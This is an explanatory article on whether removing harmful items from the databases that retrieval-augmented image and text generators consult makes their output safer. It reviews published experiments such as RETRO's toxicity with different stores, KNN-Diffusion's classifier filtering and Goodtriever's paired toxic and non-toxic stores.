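# Filtering the databases that generative models retrieve from

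## How generative models use an external store

Store filtering removes harmful or unwanted items from a collection that a generative model consults while producing new text or pictures. Many generative models rely only on what they learned in training, but some also look things up. An image generator fetches pictures that resemble the request, or a language model fetches passages relevant to the question, and the model uses that material to compose its output. The collection, or store, may be a database of images, a corpus of text such as Wikipedia, or the open web. For example, Google's image generator Nano Banana 2 uses pictures from web search to depict real things in more detail, according to Google's *Build with Nano Banana 2, our best image generation and editing model*.

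Removing harmful items from the database a generative model retrieves from might make the model safer, and deleting a picture is faster and cheaper than retraining a large model. Whether the deletion changes the output depends on what the model can already produce without the database and on what it retrieves in place of the deleted item.

### Weights and store

A model that retrieves has two sources of knowledge. Its weights, often billions of numbers set during training, hold whatever the model can produce without looking anything up. Its store is a separate body of texts or images that people can read, extend and prune. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, called the two parametric and non-parametric memory. They also gave the combination its usual name for text, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system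 fetches passages and gives them to the language model along with the user's request. Their text generator had 400 million weights, and their store held 21 million 100-word passages from Wikipedia.

Changing the store can greatly change a model's answers. In one test, researchers asked a model who held each of 82 political offices that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018. They used the 2016 Wikipedia as its store and then the 2018 version, keeping the model's weights the same. When the store matched the year in question, the model correctly named 70% of the 2016 leaders and 68% of the 2018 leaders. With the other year's store, it correctly named only 12% of the 2016 leaders and 4% of the 2018 leaders.

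*SILO Language Models* (2023) provides the clearest early test of deleting particular items rather than replacing the whole store. It describes a language model trained only on text with few legal restrictions, with copyrighted books kept in the store. The researchers had the model predict each of the seven Harry Potter novels in turn, always leaving that novel out of the store, and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. Average perplexity was 12.9 with the other six novels in the store, 16.5 with all seven removed, and 17.4 with no store at all. Deleting the six novels therefore removed about four fifths of the store's benefit, and the rest presumably came from other fiction in the store.

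*SILO Language Models* concludes from this design that data removed from the store is guaranteed not to contribute to any prediction. Nobody can guarantee this for a model's weights, because the effect of one training example is hard to find and remove after training. But the guarantee covers only the store. In the same experiment, Pythia, a model of similar size whose training data contained the novels, predicted them with a perplexity of 10.1 without a store, so deleting the novels from a store would not change that figure.

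A model with an external store also draws on its weights. Lewis and colleagues' model correctly answered 11.8% of questions for which none of the retrieved passages contained the right answer. Their generator also completed the title of Hemingway's *The Sun Also Rises* from the words "The Sun", without any retrieval. Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues (2021), in *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens*, found that their retrieval model performed only slightly worse than a comparable ordinary model when retrieval was switched off. A retrieval model can therefore work with an empty store, and anything harmful in its weights remains.

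### From query to retrieved items

A component called the retriever picks items from the store. Most retrievers use embedding, which turns a text or image into a list of numbers so that similar items lie close together. Part of this procedure is done once, in advance, and the rest runs for every request.

1. The operator cuts the store into items. Shao, He and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore*, used passages of 256 words; in an image database an item is a picture or a piece of one.
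2. An embedding model converts every item into a vector, typically of several hundred numbers, and the system saves the vectors in an index.
3. When a request arrives, an embedding model converts it into a vector of the same length.
4. The retriever computes how similar the request's vector is to the vectors in the index and ranks the items.
5. The k items at the top of the ranking, the "k nearest neighbours", go to the generator.

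The common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. For a query q and an item v, it is (q · v) / (‖q‖ ‖v‖), the sum of the products of their matching entries divided by the product of their lengths. Vectors that point the same way score 1, and vectors at right angles score 0. *Filtered Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Vector Databases* (Amanbayev, Tsan and colleagues, 2026) explains that the measure is popular for text because dividing by length makes the score depend on the vectors' direction, which represents meaning, and not on their length.

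The last step depends on the kind of model. A RAG system usually pastes the passages into the language model's input. Shao and colleagues used three, with the best match last so that it was closest to the question. An image generator can take in the embeddings of the retrieved pictures directly. In *Semi-Parametric Neural Image Synthesis*, Blattmann, Rombach and colleagues (2022) did this with four retrieved pictures, using CLIP embeddings. CLIP embeds pictures and written descriptions in one shared space, so a typed prompt can retrieve pictures.

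They also wrote down the general form of such a model:

p(x | the k items retrieved from D)

Here x is the output, D is the store, and the bar means "given". The weights determine p, the rule that turns retrieved items into a probability for each possible output. In a text model, the user's request also goes to the right of the bar. Blattmann and colleagues treated D as part of the model, like its weights.

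In the formula, D affects the output only through the k items that the retriever picks. If a store contains a million harmful pictures but none of them ranks in the top k for a given request, the output is the same as it would be without them. However, one harmful item in a store of billions strongly affects the outputs of the few requests that fetch it. The share of harmful material in a store is therefore a poor guide to the share of harmful outputs.

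Real retrievers can miss relevant items for two reasons. First, comparing a query with every vector is slow in a large store, so most systems use an approximate search that sometimes misses a true neighbour. With approximate search, Borgeaud and colleagues could query a store of 2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in 10 milliseconds. Second, Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) showed in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* that the number of dimensions in the vectors limits how many different sets of k documents any query can bring back, and that leading embedding models fail on very simple requests as a result. A retriever may therefore miss a harmful item, or the harmless one that an operator hoped would replace it.

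### What takes a deleted item's place

Suppose an image generator retrieves the three pictures in its store that are closest to the prompt (k = 3), and the prompt is "a crowd in the street at night". The five closest pictures have similarities of 0.82, 0.79, 0.74, 0.71 and 0.40 (these numbers are invented). The second picture shows a man being beaten, and the operator wants to remove it.

| What the operator does | What reaches the generator |
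|---|---|
| Nothing | Pictures 1 (0.82), 2 (0.79) and 3 (0.74) |
| Deletes picture 2 from the store | Pictures 1 (0.82), 3 (0.74) and 4 (0.71) |
| Deletes pictures 1 to 4 from the store | Picture 5 (0.40) and two pictures below 0.40 |
| Fetches three pictures, then discards picture 2 | Pictures 1 (0.82) and 3 (0.74) |
| Fetches four pictures, then discards picture 2 | Pictures 1 (0.82), 3 (0.74) and 4 (0.71) |

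When an operator deletes an item, the next nearest neighbour takes its place, so the generator still receives three pictures. Whether the deletion helps depends on picture 4, which is almost as close to the prompt as picture 2 was and may be a harmless crowd or another frame of the same beating. If harmful items lie close together, the operator has to find nearly all of them before the output changes much.

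If an operator deletes the whole neighbourhood, plain nearest-neighbour search still fills the three places with whatever pictures remain, however remote. The generator then works from pictures that have little to do with the prompt, and may produce something irrelevant or rely on its weights instead. An operator can avoid the remote items by setting a minimum similarity instead of a fixed k. With a minimum of 0.7, the search would return four pictures before the deletion and none after it, leaving the generator with only the prompt and its weights.

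Filtering after retrieval leaves the store unchanged and checks only a handful of items, but it can leave too few, which Amanbayev and colleagues describe as a known weakness. The remedy is to fetch more than the k items needed and keep the best k that pass. Some systems start at k and double the number until enough items pass, which requires repeated searches, as *Generalized Range Filtering Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search* (2026) notes. Shao and colleagues fetched 1,000 passages per query, removed duplicates and passages that overlapped with test questions, and then took the top three. They proved that for exact matches this gives the same result as cleaning the entire store first. Removing items never changes the order of those that remain, so the best survivors in the large pool are also the best survivors in the store. The same reasoning applies to any filter that checks each item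 by itself, provided that at least k items in the pool pass.

That proviso is most restrictive for the requests that matter most for safety. A database can estimate how many items to fetch by dividing k by the share of items that pass the filter. If 99% of a store is harmless, the estimate for k = 3 is just over three. But harmful items are not spread evenly. Amanbayev and colleagues distinguish the share that passes across the whole store from the share that passes among a query's own neighbours, and the two can differ widely. For a request about violence, perhaps one neighbour in ten is harmless, so the system would have to fetch about thirty items to keep three.

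Many vector databases offer an alternative to deleting an item or discarding it after the search. They can mark in advance which items satisfy a condition and return only those. An excluded item stays in the store, the search still returns k items if enough are permitted, and the operator can lift the ban later. However, each item must already carry a label to filter on, so someone must still have judged beforehand which items are harmful.

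### Five places for a filter

An operator can filter for harmful content at several points, including the store. The filter may be a person, a list of banned words or a safety classifier, which is a model that labels a text or image as safe or unsafe. The harm it can detect depends on the material it checks.

| Where the filter stands | What it can inspect | What it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, before training | Every example that will shape the weights | Items that enter the store later, and users' requests |
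| The prompt | The user's words | The items those words will fetch |
| The store, before indexing | Every item, whoever may ask for it | The request an item will meet, and the contents of the weights |
| Retrieved items, before generation | A few items, together with the request that fetched them | What the generator will make of them or add from its weights |
| The output | The finished text or picture, whatever its origin | Which item or which part of training caused it |

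A filter on the store has to assess every item, which for a large corpus means billions of words, and it has to do so without the context of a request. A filter applied after retrieval can use both the request and the item, so it can distinguish a toxicology question from a plan to poison someone if the wording reveals the difference. However, it has to run on every request, which adds delay each time.

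Researchers have studied some of these points more than others. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts 56 works on defending RAG systems by where the defence acts. Four works, the fewest in any group, protect the store itself, 12 act during retrieval, 21 act after it, and 19 control who may see what. These defences are meant to stop attackers, including those who poison a store by adding items that make the model produce what they want, so we can infer little from the count about routine clean-up of offensive content.

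In 2022, Blattmann and colleagues made three claims about image databases that one can test on any store. They claimed that removing harmful items from the database makes the model safer, that this could cost less than retraining the model on filtered data or engineering its prompts, and that a database containing only harmful items makes the model toxic.

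## Image generators with replaceable databases

The three claims come from a paper about making image generators smaller. Blattmann and colleagues, most of them at LMU Munich, objected to storing ever more training pictures in the weights of ever larger models, which few institutions can afford to train. Instead, they gave a fairly small generator a database of pictures to retrieve from, and called the result a retrieval-augmented diffusion model. With 400 million weights, it imitated ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, better than a leading conventional generator with 554 million. The paper mentions safety only in an appendix, as a possible side benefit of an editable database.

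### How the generator learns to use its database

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. During training, a program adds random noise to a picture and the network predicts that noise. After training, the network can start from pure noise and remove it step by step until a new picture appears. Blattmann and colleagues added retrieval to this procedure. Their version runs as follows for every training picture x.

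1. CLIP turns x into a vector of 512 numbers, and the retriever finds the four pictures in the database D whose vectors have the highest cosine similarity to it.
2. A second network compresses x into a smaller array of numbers, z, which makes training cheaper.
3. The program adds random noise ε to z. The amount depends on a randomly chosen step t, and the noisy version is z_t.
4. The generator receives z_t, t and the CLIP vectors of the four neighbours, and predicts ε.
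5. The training program adjusts the weights to reduce the error of the prediction.

In symbols, training looks for the weights θ that minimise the average of

‖ ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, {φ(y₁), φ(y₂), φ(y₃), φ(y₄)}) ‖²

Here ε_θ is the generator's prediction, y₁ to y₄ are the neighbours of x in D, and φ(y) is the CLIP vector of a neighbour. Training changes only θ, while the database, CLIP and the rule for choosing neighbours stay fixed.

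The network receives the neighbours' vectors, not their pixels, through cross-attention. At several layers, it compares each region of the unfinished picture with all four vectors and blends in information from each vector according to how well it matches that region.

The researchers built the database D by cutting two or three random crops from each of the 9 million photographs in OpenImages, for a total of 20 million. Finding a picture's 20 nearest neighbours took about 0.95 milliseconds. A million crops take up about 2 gigabytes, because the generator needs only their vectors. An operator can delete a picture from such a database by deleting one row of 512 numbers from a table.

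A generator that uses its own training set as the database learns to depend on that set. When Blattmann and colleagues trained one this way and then replaced its database with OpenImages, its results became much worse. They also trained a generator with OpenImages as the database, which had no pictures in common with the training set. Its results improved on most measures when they replaced OpenImages with the training set. Operators who plan to edit or replace a database therefore have reason to keep it separate from the training data from the start.

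### Changing the pictures without changing the weights

Blattmann and colleagues took the generator they had trained on ImageNet photographs and replaced its database of 20 million image crops with WikiArt, a collection of 138,000 artworks, without changing the generator's weights. The generator then produced pictures that looked like artworks and still showed what the prompt described. The same prompts did not produce such pictures with the original database.

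The researchers also compared the new generator with IC-GAN, an earlier generator that works from example pictures. Both were trained on ImageNet but drew on WikiArt to produce 50,000 pictures each. The researchers used FID, which measures the statistical distance between a set of generated pictures and a set of real ones, so lower is better. Measured against WikiArt, the new generator scored 21.5 and IC-GAN scored 24.8. The gap was much wider when the measure used CLIP's features, with the new generator at 13.0 and IC-GAN at 35.2.

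However, the swap worked poorly for things absent from the generator's training data. When supplied with a cartoon of a giraffe, for example, the generator struggled to draw a convincing one. It still needs to have learned during training how to draw what the database supplies.

In a follow-up from the same group, *Text-Guided Synthesis of Artistic Images with Retrieval-Augmented Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and Ommer (2022) trained a larger generator, with 1.3 billion weights, and gave it separate databases for single styles such as surrealism or ukiyo-e. They compared this with the usual method of adding "in the style of" to the prompt, making 70 pictures per style each way. The pictures made with the style database almost always scored higher on a style classifier. This is the closest that either paper comes to comparing database editing with prompt engineering, but it tests a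 property that the user wants, whereas a safety filter often has to work against the user's wishes.

### What the appendix claims

The appendix on societal impact mentions fake pornography and misinformation, then makes the three claims in three sentences. Blattmann and colleagues are cautious about safety and cost, writing that excluding harmful pictures from a public service "could offer a cheaper way to offer a safe model". They are more direct about a database of only harmful content, which they call "an easy way to build a toxic model".

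The researchers tested none of these claims, and the paper contains no safety experiment. They did not count harmful outputs after removing harmful pictures, fill a database with harmful pictures, or compare the costs. On the checklist that accompanied the paper, they answered "No" when asked whether they had discussed personal information or offensive content in their data. The first claim depends on the extent to which the retrieved pictures alone shape the output, which the researchers concede in the appendix "needs further investigation".

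Rombach and colleagues selected 100 million training pictures from LAION-2B-en, a collection of about 2 billion pictures from the web. They kept only large pictures and removed those with watermarks or unsafe content. They built the database from the 1.9 billion pictures they had not selected and describe no safety filter for it, so a picture excluded from training as unsafe could apparently still enter the database.

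The WikiArt swap gives the third claim some support. If outputs take on the character of a database of paintings, they should do the same with a database of gore, and anyone able to add pictures to a database could exploit this. The giraffe case suggests a limit, since a generator whose training pictures contained nothing similar might render the gore badly.

### How much of the output the database controls

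Whether the first claim holds depends on what the generator receives when a user types a prompt. Because CLIP represents text and images in the same vector space, the generator accepts a prompt's vector in place of a picture's. Blattmann and colleagues tried three kinds of input, using unusual prompts such as "A zebra-skinned panda" and "A teddy bear riding a motorcycle".

| What the generator receives | What a cleaner database changes | Results on unusual prompts |
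|---|---|---|
| The prompt's vector alone | Nothing | Best |
| The prompt's vector and the nearest pictures | Part of the input | Worse |
| The nearest pictures alone | Everything that depends on the request | Worst |

The last column is the researchers' finding. The middle column is an inference from the design, since they never tested a cleaned database.

When the generator receives only the prompt's vector, the system skips retrieval. A request for a violent picture then gives the same result whether the database is clean or full of violence, because only the weights matter. When the generator receives both the prompt's vector and the retrieved neighbours, harmless neighbours may counteract a violent prompt, but we can't tell from the design alone which will have more influence. The database filter has its full effect only when the generator receives just the neighbours, because the request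 can then affect the picture only by selecting them. Even then, the weights determine how the generator uses the pictures it receives.

This last option does badly on unusual prompts, such as one for a zebra-skinned panda, because the database probably has no matching picture. The nearest pictures may show pandas or zebras, and the instruction to combine the two is lost. This could be an advantage for safety, because a generator that cannot combine a panda with a zebra will also be bad at assembling a harmful scene from harmless pictures. But few users would want an image generator that cannot follow unusual prompts.

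The ranking in the table is based on example pictures, but measurements from a different system are consistent with it. *CPR* (Golatkar, Achille and colleagues, 2024), an Amazon paper on copyright protection, gave a ready-made generator a database of 2,000 photographs to retrieve from and scored how well each generated picture matched its prompt, out of 100.

| Input to the generator | Average score |
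|---|---|
| Prompt alone | 81.4 |
| One retrieved picture alone | 66.5 |
| Five retrieved pictures alone | 75.0 |
| Prompt combined with five retrieved pictures | 82.2 |

An operator who wanted the database to have full control would therefore have lost between 6 and 15 points on this generator. The generator was not specially trained to use neighbours, which may have made the loss larger than it would be for Blattmann and colleagues' model.

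The combination that scored best also shows how much harm can survive a perfect filter. Golatkar and colleagues aim for a weighted mixture of two sources:

p(x | prompt) = λ · p_base(x | prompt) + (1 − λ) · p_retrieved(x | prompt)

Here p_base is the ordinary generator, p_retrieved is a generator guided by the retrieved pictures, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that the operator sets. The probability of a harmful picture is the same weighted average of the two generators' probabilities. In an invented example, the ordinary generator produces a harmful picture in 40% of attempts at some prompt, and λ is 0.5. Even if the operator cleans the store so well that the guided generator never produces a harmful picture, 20% of the pictures will still be harmful. The real system only approximates this mixture, so the calculation illustrates the problem but does not predict the actual rate.

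The same paper also contains an argument for filtering. Golatkar and colleagues found that generators tend to copy parts of the pictures they retrieve, and their method aims to reduce this copying. If a harmful picture can reappear almost intact in the output, removing it from the store prevents the generator from copying it. The removal also takes effect at once, because their store was not used to train the weights.

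That last condition fails for the pictures that Blattmann and colleagues used as neighbours during training. Those pictures helped to shape the weights, which still affect the output when the generator later works from the prompt alone. The researchers also trained a comparison model on each picture's own vector instead of its neighbours' vectors, and it generated poor pictures from text. Training with neighbours had evidently had a lasting effect on the other models. Deleting a picture from the database after training cannot reverse this effect, although nobody has measured whether any harmful content persists in the weights as a result.

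The database influences the output most directly when there is no prompt. The system then draws a picture from D at random, favouring pictures that were often useful as neighbours in training, and gives that picture's neighbours to the generator. Removing all the violent pictures from D would also remove them from the possible starting points. But a public service, which is the use the appendix discusses, normally works from prompts.

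The database had less control in the software that accompanied the larger model. By default, a copy of the sampling script on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and code, uses only the prompt, so deleting the entire database would not change the pictures. If the user switches the neighbours on, the script adds ten retrieved pictures to the prompt's vector. It has no option for using neighbours alone.

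### Filtering neighbours by a classifier's score

In *KNN-Diffusion*, Sheynin, Ashual and colleagues (2022) did filter what an image generator retrieved and measure the result, although their goal was to make the images more beautiful. Their generator, built at Meta, always receives the prompt's vector together with the pictures nearest to it. They trained it on 69 million pictures without using the captions. Like Blattmann and colleagues, they found that they could replace the database after training, in their case with a collection of stickers or the results of a Google Images search.

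Their filter works after retrieval. A classifier gives each neighbour a score s, and the system keeps the neighbour only if

L ≤ s < H

where L and H are thresholds that the operator chooses. For a safety filter, s might be the estimated probability that a picture is violent, with L at 0 and H at some low value.

Sheynin and colleagues used a public classifier that rates how attractive a picture is. For each prompt, they retrieved a set of neighbours, sorted them by score and divided them into five equal groups. They then generated pictures from each group. The more attractive the neighbours were on average, the more attractive the generated pictures were.

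This is evidence that filtering can work. The prompt's vector was present throughout, so neighbours can change the output even when the prompt also influences it. The researchers did not retrain the generator, and any classifier that gives a score could replace theirs.

Another of their tests suggests that a filter could wrongly remove many harmless pictures with little damage to average image quality, provided its mistakes were spread evenly. They measured the generator's FID (lower is better) on a standard set of captioned photographs while using only part of the database. It scored 13.9 with 10% of the pictures and 13.7 with 70%, compared with 12.5 in the main result. A filter that removed nearly everything on one subject, such as medicine or war, could still ruin the results for that subject.

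The aesthetic test cannot settle whether filtering makes the images safe. Most prompts don't specify beauty, so the neighbours could determine how attractive the image was. A prompt that asks for a beating puts violence into its own vector, which harmless neighbours would have to counteract. The test also always had attractive neighbours to keep, because every set has a most attractive fifth, whereas a violent prompt may have no harmless neighbours.

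The measure of success also differs. Attractiveness can be judged by the average, since a few ugly pictures do not matter, but safety depends on the few failures, and a curve of averages cannot show how many there were. The test also doesn't show how much harm a classifier's mistakes could do, because a picture that is slightly less attractive than its score suggests harms nobody. A safety classifier that misses one picture in a hundred may let through the very picture a determined user is looking for.

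### Retrieval in the generators of 2025 and 2026

Both of these systems needed a generator that had been trained to use neighbours. Many newer generators already accept reference pictures, so developers can add retrieval to them without further training. *ImageRAG* (Shalev-Arkushin, Gal and colleagues, 2025) did this with three existing generators, OmniGen, SDXL and FLUX, to help them draw rare things, such as a particular species of bird.

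The generator first draws a picture from the prompt alone. A vision-language model, which takes both pictures and text as input, then checks whether the picture matches the prompt. If it does not, the vision-language model lists what is missing and writes a detailed caption for each missing thing. The retriever uses CLIP to find the picture closest to each caption in a store of 350,000 pictures from the web. The generator then draws the picture again, using the retrieved pictures as references.

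The gains were large for obscure species. On 1,000 categories from iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs, an automated score (on a scale of 0 to 1) rose from 0.07 to 0.56 for OmniGen, from 0.07 to 0.31 for FLUX and from 0.51 to 0.70 for SDXL. In a study limited to prompts where the first attempt had failed, human judges found the missing object in 84% to 92% of the new pictures, depending on the generator.

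In their ethics statement, Shalev-Arkushin and colleagues repeat the first of the 2022 claims in a milder form, pointing out that users can filter unwanted pictures out of an external dataset. Like Blattmann and colleagues, they report no test of whether filtering makes the output safer.

In this design, the filter would have a narrow role because the system consults the store only after the generator has failed. If a user asks for something harmful that the generator can already draw, the first attempt succeeds and the system never consults the store. Filtering would only stop retrieval from helping the system draw harmful things that the generator cannot draw unaided, perhaps the emblem of a little-known extremist group.

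In *ImageRAG*, the generators relied almost entirely on the text when the references had nothing to do with the prompt, for example a bird for a prompt about a dog. An aggressive filter that removed every image close to a harmful prompt would therefore leave the generator to rely on its weights. The system can also reject references below a minimum similarity, with much the same result.

Some commercial products now use the web as their database. *Developer Guide* (Schmid, 2026) presents image search as a new feature of Google's Nano Banana 2. The technology news site The Decoder reported that developers could at first use the feature through Google's API, but that it was missing from the Gemini app.

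Google's developer guide *Nano Banana image generation* describes two kinds of search. With ordinary web search, the generator can use facts such as a weather forecast but receives no pictures from the results. With image search, it receives pictures from the web as visual context. A developer has to turn image search on, and can use it with or without ordinary search.

Google's documentation states that image search cannot be used to search for people. This restriction is cruder than removing individual pictures, but it does not depend on a classifier to judge each one. It presumably makes it harder to produce fake pictures of real people whom the model could not draw without search. Google describes no other filter on sources in the sections on search, such as a list of banned sites or a setting for violent content, though it may well screen its search results without mentioning it there.

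A developer who uses this feature cannot clean the store in the way the 2022 appendix described, because the store belongs to other people and constantly changes. The developer can still check the sources afterwards. Along with each picture, Google returns the search queries the model used and the addresses of the source images and of the pages they came from. It also requires applications to link to those pages. An application could compare the addresses with its own list of banned sites and withhold the picture if any matched, although the developer would already have paid for the generation.

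Users can also bypass the search by uploading pictures. Nano Banana 2 accepts up to 14 reference pictures with a prompt, including up to four of characters whose appearance should be preserved in the result. One of Google's examples combines five separate pictures of people into an office group photo. Someone who cannot retrieve a photograph of a person through image search can upload one instead, and a filter on the database does not check the upload.

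## Toxic and cleaner text stores in language models

Researchers have measured whether a cleaner store makes a text model's output less harmful, which they had not done for image models. The most direct early test used RETRO, the retrieval model that Borgeaud and colleagues introduced in 2021. RETRO and the other text generators in the early tests are small and old by 2026 standards. They continue whatever text they receive, and nobody had trained them to refuse.

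### How RETRO uses retrieved passages

RETRO divides text into chunks of 64 tokens. While writing a chunk, it uses stored passages that resemble the previous one. Each passage comes with the 64 tokens that followed it in the original document, so the model can also use the similar text's continuation. If a user's text resembles an abusive forum post, the store may supply both a similar post and the abuse that followed it.

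A small separate network encodes the retrieved passages. The main network uses them through cross-attention, as Blattmann and colleagues' image generator does with its neighbours. Borgeaud and colleagues apply cross-attention chunk by chunk, at every third layer starting with the sixth, and call it chunked cross-attention. The passages can influence every word the model generates, but they never become part of the text it is continuing. A passage that matches poorly may have almost no effect.

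Borgeaud and colleagues wrote that updating the text store is "orders of magnitude cheaper than re-training a model from scratch", thinking mainly of new facts and changes in language. They added that if some of the data caused toxic or biased output, an operator could filter it from the store afterwards. Blattmann and colleagues made both claims about images the following year. But Borgeaud and colleagues also warned that retrieval might worsen the biases in the data, and that the choice of passages could add further bias. They left the effect on toxicity to later research.

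### RETRO's toxicity with two stores

Wang, Ping and colleagues (2023), most of them at Nvidia, did that research in *Shall We Pretrain Autoregressive Language Models with Retrieval?* Borgeaud and colleagues had not released their code or trained models, so the Nvidia team rebuilt RETRO. They compared a version with 1.5 billion weights to a GPT with 1.3 billion weights, an ordinary language model without a store. Both models learned from the same 330 billion tokens, which included Wikipedia and a large amount of web text. RETRO's store held the same text, cut into 5.3 billion chunks.

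The test used 10,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of 100,000 sentence openings, some of them toxic themselves. Each model wrote 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for every prompt, and RETRO searched its store again after every two tokens. Perspective API, an online service that rates how toxic a text is, gave each continuation a score from 0 to 1. If s_ij is the score of continuation j for prompt i, the two measures are:

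expected maximum toxicity = the average over all prompts i of max(s_i1, …, s_i25)

toxicity probability = the share of prompts i for which max(s_i1, …, s_i25) ≥ 0.5

Both measures are strict because they depend on the most toxic of 25 continuations per prompt. If every continuation had a 2% chance of being toxic, about 40% of prompts would still produce at least one toxic continuation.

Wang and colleagues tested two retrieval stores, the full training corpus and Wikipedia alone. They also tested filtering after retrieval, fetching 2, 5 or 10 neighbours and giving the model the two that Perspective API rated least toxic.

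| Model and store | Neighbours fetched | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability, all prompts | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, no store | – | 0.44 | 37% | 74% | 27% |
| RETRO, training corpus | 2 | 0.46 | 40% | 76% | 30% |
| RETRO, training corpus | 5 | 0.46 | 39% | 77% | 29% |
| RETRO, training corpus | 10 | 0.46 | 39% | 76% | 29% |
| RETRO, Wikipedia | 2 | 0.43 | 35% | 73% | 25% |
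| RETRO, Wikipedia | 5 | 0.43 | 35% | 71% | 26% |
| RETRO, Wikipedia | 10 | 0.43 | 35% | 71% | 26% |

RETRO was more toxic than GPT when it retrieved from its training corpus, although both models had been trained on the same text. Wang and colleagues then scored the toxicity of the retrieved passages. Passages from the training corpus averaged 0.177, compared with 0.146 for the continuations RETRO generated using that store. Passages from Wikipedia averaged 0.132.

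The researchers concluded that toxic prompts tend to retrieve toxic passages, which make the problem worse, but the evidence for this explanation is weak. They pointed to a larger increase in toxicity on toxic prompts than on others. Expected maximum toxicity did rise more on toxic prompts, by 0.02 compared with 0.01 on the rest, but toxicity probability rose by two or three percentage points on both kinds of prompt.

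### Why the cleaner store helped so little

Wang and colleagues emphasise the drop in toxicity probability from GPT's 37% to RETRO's 35%. For an operator who wants to clean an existing retrieval model's store, the better comparison is the same RETRO model with its two stores, where the probability fell from 40% to 35%. The larger store already included Wikipedia, so the switch was in effect a huge deletion that left only Wikipedia, and it reduced the probability by one eighth.

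One reason is that the deletion did not change the weights, which had been trained on the whole corpus, including its toxic parts. GPT reached 37% with no store. Nobody reported how toxic RETRO was with retrieval switched off, so we can't tell how much of its remaining 35% came from the weights rather than the passages.

The prompt also affects how toxic the output is. Even with Wikipedia as the store, more than 70% of toxic prompts led to at least one toxic continuation, compared with about a quarter of non-toxic prompts. A continuation of 20 tokens leaves little room to change the tone. Newer models without a store behave similarly. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) reports expected maximum toxicity between 0.81 and 0.86 for Gemma, Bloom and Mistral models of about 7 billion weights when the prompts were toxic. The tests differ too much to compare these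 figures with RETRO's, but filtering a store could not have lowered them because these models don't use one.

The passages RETRO retrieved from Wikipedia were only about a quarter less toxic on average than those it retrieved from the full corpus. Wikipedia has articles on slurs, crimes and wars, and RETRO may retrieve them when given a toxic prompt.

Filtering after retrieval had even less effect. Choosing the two least toxic neighbours out of ten, instead of the nearest two, lowered the overall figure by one point with the training corpus and not at all with Wikipedia. Wang and colleagues suspect that the more distant neighbours resembled the text too little, so RETRO's cross-attention made little use of them. The filter also had no upper limit on toxicity, so if all ten neighbours were abusive, it passed on the two least abusive ones.

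Replacing the store avoided retraining the RETRO model, which had taken 13,440 GPU-hours to train. But a small, clean store is less useful. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, RETRO chose the true answer 24.8% of the time with the full corpus and 24.2% with Wikipedia, compared with 23.4% for GPT. Borgeaud and colleagues found a much larger drop in how well their own RETRO predicted a set of Wikipedia articles. Its perplexity was 19.0 with Wikipedia as the store and 10.2 with a web corpus about 40 times as large.

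### Goodtriever's store of toxic comments

A store of toxic text can also make a model safer. *GOODTRIEVER* (Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues, 2023) gives a language model one store of toxic comments and another of non-toxic ones. At each step of generation, the system raises the probability of words typical of the non-toxic store and lowers the probability of words typical of the toxic one.

The comments came from a public dataset that human annotators had rated. The toxic store held about 264,000 comments that at least half of the annotators had called toxic, and the non-toxic store held 1.16 million that no annotator had. For every position in every comment, the store keeps a vector for the words so far, along with the word that came next. When the model is about to write a word, the system finds the 1,024 nearest vectors in each store and looks at which words followed them. Closer neighbours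 count for more. This gives two sets of probabilities for the next word, which the system combines with the model's own:

p(w) ∝ p_model(w) · ( p_nontoxic(w) / p_toxic(w) )^α

Here w is a possible next word, ∝ means "proportional to", and α sets how strongly the stores influence the result. As an example with invented probabilities, suppose the text so far is "You are such an", only three words are possible, and α is 1.

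| Next word | Model alone | Non-toxic store | Toxic store | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| idiot | 50% | 10% | 80% | 3% |
| artist | 30% | 50% | 10% | 63% |
| optimist | 20% | 40% | 10% | 34% |

For "idiot", the calculation is 0.5 × 0.1 / 0.8 = 0.0625. The other two words come to 1.5 and 0.8, and dividing each of the three results by their sum gives the last column. Pozzobon and colleagues used α = 2 for GPT-2, which would lower the probability of "idiot" to below 0.1%.

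They tested the method on 10,000 non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, again with 25 continuations of 20 tokens each. They also measured fluency as the perplexity of the continuations under a larger model.

| Model | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 0.39 → 0.22 | 25% → 4% | 24.7 → 27.1 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.38 → 0.23 | 25% → 4% | 33.9 → 29.2 |
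| OPT 6.7B | 0.45 → 0.31 | 39% → 16% | 31.0 → 33.1 |

These reductions are far larger than the one RETRO got from Wikipedia. On non-toxic prompts, RETRO's toxicity probability was 25% with Wikipedia, compared with 27% for GPT. The models and the versions of Perspective API differed, but the design probably explains most of the gap. A harmless passage may have no effect on RETRO's output, whereas Goodtriever uses its stores to adjust the probability of every word directly, after the model has made its prediction.

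GPT-2 large took 77% longer to write a continuation with the two stores than without them. The best earlier method, DExperts, trains one extra model on toxic text and another on non-toxic text and combines their predictions in a similar way. DExperts reached a toxicity probability of 2% but took 212% longer than GPT-2 alone.

### What deleting the toxic text would do

An operator who followed the 2022 advice and removed everything harmful would empty Goodtriever's toxic store, leaving the formula with nothing to divide by. If the system then treated all words as equally typical of toxic text, "idiot" in the example would have a probability of 18% rather than 3%. The non-toxic store would still make the other two words more likely, but the system would have no data showing that "idiot" is typical of abusive comments.

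Pozzobon and colleagues did not test the non-toxic store alone, so the real loss is unknown. With the toxic store alone, toxicity probability was still only 4%, but the text became less fluent, with a perplexity of 38.5. In a trial with 100 prompts, a toxic store of about 10,000 tokens, a thousandth of the full store, still kept expected maximum toxicity near 0.23, but the continuations became much more repetitive.

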